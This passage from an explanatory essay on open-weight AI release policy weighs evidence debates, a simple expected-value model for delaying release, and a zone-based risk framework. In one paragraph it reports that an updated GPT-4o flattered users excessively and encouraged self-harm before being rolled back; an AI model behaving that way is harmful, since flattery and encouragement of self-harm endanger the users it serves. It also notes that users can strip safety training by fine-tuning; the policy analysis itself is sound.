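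They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government AI institute. They expect the cost to be low because large developers already do, or have promised to do, much of this work.

Casper and colleagues also argue that existing evidence is biased because harms that are hard to measure get less attention, companies choose what to disclose, and the industry funds or employs many AI researchers. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. They point out that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* didn't list the company ties of five of its authors, including a vice president at Meta, which publishes open-weight models.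 An October 2024 update mentioned that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The paper should have disclosed these ties, though they don't show that its argument is wrong.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani, Casper and Hadfield-Menell later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which concludes that poor tracking of open models makes their drawbacks and benefits hard to weigh. Casper and colleagues seem right that a lack of evidence is no reason to oppose rules that produce it, provided the rules impose little burden. But some of their 15 measures would do little for open-weight models. A developer can't report on how people use a model on their own computers, and users can remove labels from what it produces. Better process rules would improve the evidence gathered before a release much more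 than the evidence gathered after it.

The hardest decision about an open model is whether to publish it, and that decision is also a substantive one. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can justify waiting before making a rule about such decisions. But developers may publish the weights while the government waits.

### What waiting costs

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than three million downloads a month. If testers had found a similar problem in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

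Because nobody can undo a release, waiting is valuable if people will learn something in the meantime. Let B be the benefit of releasing now, B′ the smaller benefit of releasing after a delay, H the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous, and p the probability that it is. If testing during the delay would reliably reveal the danger, releasing now is better only when:

B − p × H > (1 − p) × B′

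Suppose B is 100, B′ is 80 and H is 500, all in the same units, and the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing now is worth 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50 on average. Waiting, and then releasing only if the model is safe, is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. Waiting is therefore better even though the model is probably harmless. With these values of B, B′ and H, it is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%.

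If testing reveals nothing, the developer should have released at once, because it faces the same choice six months later, when the benefit is smaller and a release is worth 80 − 50 = 30 on average. Tests can reveal a good deal about hacking skill before release, but the law restricts the most relevant tests for abusive imagery, and much of the evidence about it appears only once people use the model. NTIA could therefore argue that a ban would reduce what researchers learn, while its critics could argue that learning from a release comes too late to prevent the harm.

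Waiting also achieves less if someone else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. NTIA noted that the risks would persist if other governments did not restrict their own developers. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody waits, and small increases in risk can add up across releases.

### The benefits that marginal risk leaves out

Marginal risk covers only the harm side of the decision to publish a model. The benefits also matter, and they may outweigh considerable added harm or be too small to justify even a little. The *2025 AI Action Plan* mentions benefits for startups that don't want to depend on one supplier, businesses and governments with data too sensitive to send to a closed service, and academics who need the weights for their experiments. Publishing a model can also help safety research. When DeepSeek published R1, outside researchers could study the inside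 of a model close to the best of its time.

A fair comparison would use the same baseline for benefits as for harms. If a hospital would otherwise have used a closed model or an older open one, the new model's benefit is only its improvement over that model. Marginal benefits are just as hard to measure as marginal harms. The House committee found that American companies chose Chinese open-weight models for their low cost, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to adapt them. This is good evidence that the models are useful to those companies, but so much use is untracked that nobody can add up the total value.

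Even with totals for both benefits and harms, someone would have to decide how to compare them. The company that saves money and the woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image are separate parties, and the data can't establish how much money saved would offset the harm to her. Benefits also differ between models, so the fact that a language model helps small firms find flaws in their software is not a reason to publish an image generator.

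### A framework for release decisions

The November 2026 *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, is an attempt to make such decisions without a precise estimate. It covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, reducing the risks and deciding who is responsible for them throughout a model's life.

Developers are to consider four things together. Three of them determine how much risk a release creates: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do once someone has modified it. The fourth is society's resilience, meaning how well people and institutions can withstand the harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the first three exceed what society can absorb. The result places the model in one of three zones:

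| Zone | Condition | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from modified versions | Publish the weights, document the model and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take precautions | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer the model only as a service for now |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

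The framework makes up for some of the missing evidence with a margin of safety. Developers should set lower thresholds for dangerous capabilities in open models than in closed ones, and test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make. They should retest after any major change to the model.

Users can often undo safety training, so the framework favours precautions that take effect earlier. One of the most promising is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Studies have found that models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers try to fix afterwards. But a user can still give the model the missing information later.

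This is more cautious than allowing release until someone proves marginal harm, because the developer has to examine the risk before publishing. However, the framework gives no numbers for the four considerations or for how to combine them, and calls for a "holistic judgment" instead. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer with a commercial interest in publishing, such as Z.ai, could usually find reasons to choose the green zone. The framework recommends outside audits for the most capable models, which would help, but it cannot require them.

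It also offers little protection against the best-documented harm. It applies only to general-purpose models near the frontier, and its red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI. It does not cover small image generators, which also fell below the size threshold in the 2023 executive order. Filtering training data might make such models less useful for abuse, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists extending data filtering beyond text as an unsolved problem.
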